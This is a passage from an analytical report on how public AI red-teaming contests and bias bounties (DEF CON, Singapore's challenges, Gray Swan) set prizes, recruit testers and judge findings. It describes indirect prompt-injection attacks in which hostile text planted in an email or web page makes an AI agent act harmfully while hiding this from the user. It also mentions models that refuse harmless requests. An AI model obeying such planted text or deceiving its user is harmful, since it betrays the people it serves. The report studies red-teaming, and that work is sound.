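Repairs are the least documented outcome. The 2024 DEF CON event is the only one with a change traceable to a particular tester's report, and only Google reports a repair rate. Gray Swan gave its attack data to its sponsors, but that does not show that they fixed anything.

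### How voluntary the civic events were

The organisers of the 2023 event at DEF CON made the strongest appeal to the public good. According to the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the event was a prototype for later ones and helped create norms for testing language models for "risks to rights and safety". The organisers also matched each task to a principle in the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

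The event was also a contest, and the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list a prize of a $4,500 graphics card for each of the three highest scorers. The other 2,241 participants won nothing, though SeedAI, a nonprofit that helped run the event, paid for 220 students to fly in from 18 states. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* describes this group as community college students and people from organisations that usually get new technology late.

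The three cards offered as prizes were together worth $13,500, or about $6 per participant. About 2,500 people were queueing before the doors opened on the first day. Publicity and the chance to attack models from eight developers probably attracted more of them than the prizes did.

The 2024 US pilot is harder to classify because Kennedy and colleagues explain who could enrol and what they tested, but do not say whether anyone received pay or prizes. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The pilot was a first round, and some of the 30 highest scorers would get places at a later in-person event, so ambitious participants had a reason to aim for a high score even if no money was offered.

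Singapore's 2024 challenge awarded prizes to individuals and teams, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), which does not give their value. The Japanese delegates came from universities, a research centre, an industry association and a government-backed safety institute, so some may have been on salary while they tested. The organisers gave prizes again in 2026, which IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes as token.

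Two of these three events had prizes, and the third may have, so none is good evidence of what people do when organisers offer nothing. They are better evidence of what people do when most participants can expect no money but the event has official backing, interesting targets and a scoreboard.

### What the contests and bounties paid for

Gray Swan's contests had much larger prizes. In the spring of 2025, participants could win money for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to succeed at a task, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan also rewarded newcomers for their first success and anyone who caught a model refusing a harmless request. The ten highest scorers got fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the UK's AI Security Institute.

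*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller round that followed in late 2025. Participants planted hostile text in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing.

The prize pool came to about $86 per participant in both contests, although one pool was four times as large as the other. Contest theory predicts something like this, because people should keep entering until the average reward is no longer worth their time. But two contests are too few to establish a pattern, and DEF CON attracted people with about $6 per participant in 2023 and $20 in 2024.

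Gray Swan held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a participating developer. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored the October relaunch, which offered $300,000 in prizes. No results were available by early December.

Despite the increase in money, fewer people were both able and willing to do the work, Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Fooling a chatbot used to take little more than skill with words, but attacking an agent requires setting up a realistic environment. The contest's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thought the number would be falling if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

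The relaunch therefore offered more than cash. Beginners can practise between contests and earn certificates, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to work on tests for its clients. If participation rises, the company will find it hard to tell whether the prizes, the training or the prospect of work caused the increase.

Bias bounties reward people for showing that an AI system treats groups unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five such programmes run between 2021 and 2024, all by American organisations. Twitter held the first, on a tool that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. The company had already studied the tool's bias and partly withdrawn it, so the contest carried little risk. Five entries shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants received nothing.

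The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 in a contest to find bias in a chatbot. First place paid $9,000, and everyone who got through the qualifying stage received $250. Humane Intelligence held three contests in 2024 with prize pools of about $10,000 each. The remaining public programme, from the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers, was closer to an engineering competition than to red-teaming because it asked people to build software that labelled faces by skin tone, gender and age.

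AI developers also run standing bounties, but these cover only some kinds of harmful behaviour. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Google defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three of them in its reward programme. Reports about harmful content went to a separate channel. OpenAI also had separate forms for its bug bounty and for harmful content, though the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March does pay for some harmful behaviour.

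Many researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues did not know that these channels existed or which one applied to their finding. A developer may therefore receive few reports of biased answers even when people have noticed them, because those people did not know where to report them or saw that the developer paid only for reports of other flaws.

### Who took part and who won

In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, 161 people won money, about 8 percent of participants. The ten highest scorers together won about $53,700, or 31 percent of the prize pool.

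Gray Swan split the prize money among several kinds of achievement, and only $10,000 depended on finishing in the top ten. The top ten still won another $43,700 in the other categories, 27 percent of the money offered there. Because of these categories, the person who finished fourth earned more than the winner, $9,262 compared with $7,332.

The five testers who tied for first place may have succeeded at every task on every model, since each had 924 successes, which is exactly 44 tasks multiplied by 21 models. If those were all the combinations that counted, more skill or effort could not have raised their scores, and an organiser who wanted new findings from them would have needed to add tasks rather than offer bigger prizes.

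A few people also dominated the contest in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on many tasks with only small changes and found five families of them. Four of the families each came from a single person, so the contest's main discoveries would have been quite different without those four people.

Cash prizes may not be the reason for this concentration. The most active tenth of unpaid volunteers on Zooniverse did 79 percent of the work, so a small group seems to do most of the work with or without prizes. Prizes may still affect who is in that group.

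Results were less concentrated at DEF CON in 2023. The three winners had 58 accepted submissions, about 2 percent of the total. Their acceptance rate was 81 percent, compared with 42 percent for everyone. (The organisers' slides put the overall rate at 45 percent, which does not match their counts.) TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that people tested in 50-minute slots, which left skilled testers little time to pull ahead.

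Members of the Chinese delegation won all three individual prizes at Singapore's 2024 exercise. In 2026 each country had separate prizes, so a speaker of Lao or Burmese had to outscore only a few people from their own country. Separate prizes spread rewards across languages even if the best overall scores all come from one place.

Bias bounty winners came mainly from quantitative fields, although most of the contests were open to the public. Twitter's winners included a doctoral student in computer science, a machine-learning engineer and an electrical engineer who also researched human rights. The Department of Defense said entrants needed no coding experience, but a security professional won its contest. Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners of Humane Intelligence's contests came from engineering, data science and mathematics, with a few from fields such as technology policy.

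The tasks explain part of this. Twitter asked for code that reproduced the harm. Humane Intelligence's first contest paid $800 for a winning set of prompts and $1,500 for a statistical model that predicted which prompts would succeed. Its second contest had no beginners' level. The third accepted essays about fairness in choosing where to plant trees, and its winners included someone with a background in ecology and sustainable development.

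It is harder to tell whether people from other fields lost or never entered, because Kucenko and colleagues looked up the careers of the winners, not of everyone who took part. If 90 percent of entrants were engineers, a mostly engineering list of winners would not show whether the judging favoured engineers. In that case, the organisers would need to change their invitations before changing their rules.

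People without technical training can do very well when the task suits them. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson believes a student from a non-technical field could still become competent without years of experience, though the move to agents has made getting started harder.

### What the judges could count

An organiser with thousands of submissions needs failures that a judge can recognise quickly. A judge can quickly check whether a leaked card number is correct, but it may take somebody who grew up in a region to decide whether a remark about it is insulting.

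At DEF CON in 2023, participants could choose among the 21 tasks, and the organisers published how many conversations each one received.

| Task for the tester | What the judge had to check | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model reveal a hidden card number | Whether the number matched | 2,350 |
| Make it get a calculation wrong | Whether the answer was wrong | 1,668 |
| Make it describe an invented place as real | Whether the place existed | 1,069 |
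| Make it call one group less valuable than another | What the statement implied | 773 |
| Make it misstate a US law | Whether the claim was false and could influence people | 435 |
| Make it do something harmful only in a language other than English | Answers in both languages | 414 |
| Make it misstate citizens' rights | Whether the claim was false and could influence people | 275 |
| Make it treat a majority and a minority inconsistently | Answers about both groups | 191 |

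If testers had spread their conversations evenly, each task would have received about 830. The card number task received nearly three times that number, and the task comparing majority and minority groups received less than a quarter of it. Testers had 50 minutes, so they had good reason to avoid tasks that needed two sets of answers or a search through Wikipedia. The rules required Wikipedia as proof for several kinds of false claim.

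As far as the figures can be compared, points did little to correct this. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that a false claim about political history earned 20 points and bias against a group earned 50. The political history task received 741 conversations, and the task on a group's value received 773. The harder task might have received fewer without the extra points, so the reward could have had some effect.

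The pattern fits the idea that scoring draws people towards quick tasks, but it has other possible causes. Extracting a secret number is fun and sounds like hacking, which suits the crowd at DEF CON. The totals also count conversations rather than people. Someone who failed five times to get the card number added five conversations to that task's total, so a difficult task could look popular.

Singapore's 2024 challenge is the best evidence that a contest with prizes can find cultural harm. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) explains that testers earned points for the number of biased answers they produced, the range of topics they covered, going into depth and avoiding repetition. In four hours, the 45 testers made 1,335 successful attempts, about 30 each, or one every eight minutes per tester.

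IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* attributes 26 percent of the successes to gender, 23 percent each to race or religion and to region or nationality, and 19 percent to social class. The rest concerned problems specific to one country, such as caste in India. Points for breadth may have helped produce this range, but the delegations had also agreed on their countries' main concerns in workshops beforehand. An organiser who copied the points without the workshops might get a narrower range.

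This approach moved much of the work from testers to judges. Each delegation included an annotator who spoke English and the regional language. The organisers wrote a guide to what counted as harmful, trained the annotators to use it and consulted each country about borderline cases. IMDA found the checking slow and labour-intensive, even with only a few dozen testers.

The scoring probably also shaped the findings, because testers scored higher if they needed fewer messages. The organisers wanted short examples that they could turn into automatic tests, and 86 percent of successes took a single message. IMDA presents this as a sign that bias is easy to bring out. It may be, but testers rewarded for short exchanges had little reason to look for prejudice that appears only after a long conversation. According to the University of Tokyo, participants thought that students and volunteers with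 more time for careful testing and analysis would suit future events best.

By 2026, the organisers had switched to a format that needed no annotators. They hid a piece of text in each app, and testers earned points by extracting it. The first person to solve a task got the most points, and the task's value fell as others solved it. IMDA attributes the change to concern about apps that leak personal or company data. The new format also made judging almost instant, but it did not test for stereotypes.

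Local knowledge still mattered because, on average, the apps leaked data more readily in regional languages under most types of attack, which an English-only exercise would have missed. Organisers can therefore score quickly across several languages if they recruit people who speak them and choose a harm that looks the same in each.

The CSET researcher's first successful report at DEF CON in 2024 included text in Japanese and Korean. From the second day, the organisers accepted only reports in English, because the judges had trouble assessing other languages. After that, participants who knew of a flaw in Korean could earn a bounty for it only if they could demonstrate it in English.

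That event also went furthest in rewarding longer reports. To earn the highest bounty, testers had to collect hundreds of answers and show that the failure was systematic. The winning report dealt with false legal information, a harm that few conversations at DEF CON had addressed a year earlier. One report is not enough to establish that the bounty caused the difference, but it shows that a cash reward can support slow work if the organiser pays for documentation and gives feedback on drafts.

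Automatic judging let Gray Swan handle far more attempts than any panel could read. In the spring of 2025, an AI system judged each attempt first, and people at the AI Security Institute handled appeals. Testers beat all 22 models on all 44 of the organisers' tasks. The 62,000 successes averaged 64 for each of the 968 combinations of model and task, so most could only add new ways of causing a failure that somebody had already demonstrated.

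Variety of that kind helps developers train models to resist attacks, but it does little to uncover harms that were not on the list. To find such harms, an organiser could reserve part of the prize money for reports that fit none of the set tasks and have people judge those reports.

Many of the successful attacks were also unreliable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 of them from the later contest, some failed even on the model they had originally beaten. The rules rewarded a single success, so testers had no reason to check whether an attack would work again. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires some attacks to work at least half the time, so testers must repeat those attacks to be paid.

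Twitter gave more points to harms that affected more people. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people. If a score multiplies severity by the number of users affected, a mild flaw that affects a million users will outscore a severe one that affects 2,000, unless the second is more than 500 times as severe.

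Bounties sometimes catch subtle harms. The winner of the Department of Defense contest, a security professional rather than a cultural expert, found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. But most Americans are familiar with these prejudices, and an outsider would be much more likely to overlook a caste stereotype or an insult about a Korean province.

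### Why the exercises cannot be ranked

An organiser might want to know which offer bought the most. Three of the exercises published enough figures for a rough calculation.

| Exercise | Prize money per participant | Valid findings per participant | Prize money per valid finding | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | $6 | 1.2 | $5.00 | 15% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $86 | 31 | $2.77 | 3.4% |
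| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $86 | 19 | $4.63 | 3.2% |

Gray Swan's event, which offered large prizes, produced far more findings per participant than DEF CON's, which offered small ones. However, a much larger share of attempts succeeded at DEF CON, counting each conversation as one attempt. Neither comparison is fair, because DEF CON participants had 50-minute slots and Gray Swan participants had several weeks. Singapore's testers found as much per person in four hours as Gray Swan's did in a month, with prizes that may have been worth very little, but they were looking for stereotypes in everyday conversation, a much easier target.

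The choice of models can affect attack success rates more than any reward does. In the late 2025 contest, the same people, competing for the same prizes, succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts against one model and 0.5 percent against another. Attacks also succeeded about twice as often when agents used tools such as email as when they wrote code.

Developers have also made models much harder to beat since Gray Swan started its contests in September 2024. At that time, according to Kahn, clever testers could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. Organisers may have raised prizes because models became harder to beat. A chart of all the exercises could then show success rates falling as prizes rose, even if the larger prizes made people try harder.

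Access and training differed between events. Twitter gave entrants the code of its tool. At DEF CON in 2024, testers could use software that ran hundreds of prompts, while a year earlier they had typed messages to a model chosen at random. A tester with automatic tools can document a pattern in an afternoon that someone typing by hand might never establish. Singapore's experts had a day of training beforehand, so crediting their results to the prizes alone would overlook the training.

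Publicity affects who comes. The director of the White House science office spent an hour trying the tasks at DEF CON in 2023, and more people queued on the first morning than took part in the whole event. An unknown charity offering three graphics cards would be unlikely to attract 2,000 testers. A company that copied Gray Swan's prizes would still lack its established community and the job interviews that came with winning.

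Totals also depend on how long testing continues. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. A contest that ran twice as long would probably have reported about twice as many successes, even if it were no better designed. A count of distinct flaws should level off as testers exhaust the obvious ones, so it cannot be compared directly with a count of successes.

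Comparisons within one exercise avoid many of these problems, since the testers, publicity and judges stay the same. A recurring contest such as Gray Swan's could measure the effect of rewards by doubling the prize for a random half of the new tasks in each round. If the tasks with doubled prizes received more attempts, the organisers could check the logs to see whether the extra work came from new people or from testers who had left the other tasks. They could also repeat the successful attacks to see whether the extra findings were reliable. This design would not measure how people test for free, because everyone in the contest would be competing for money.
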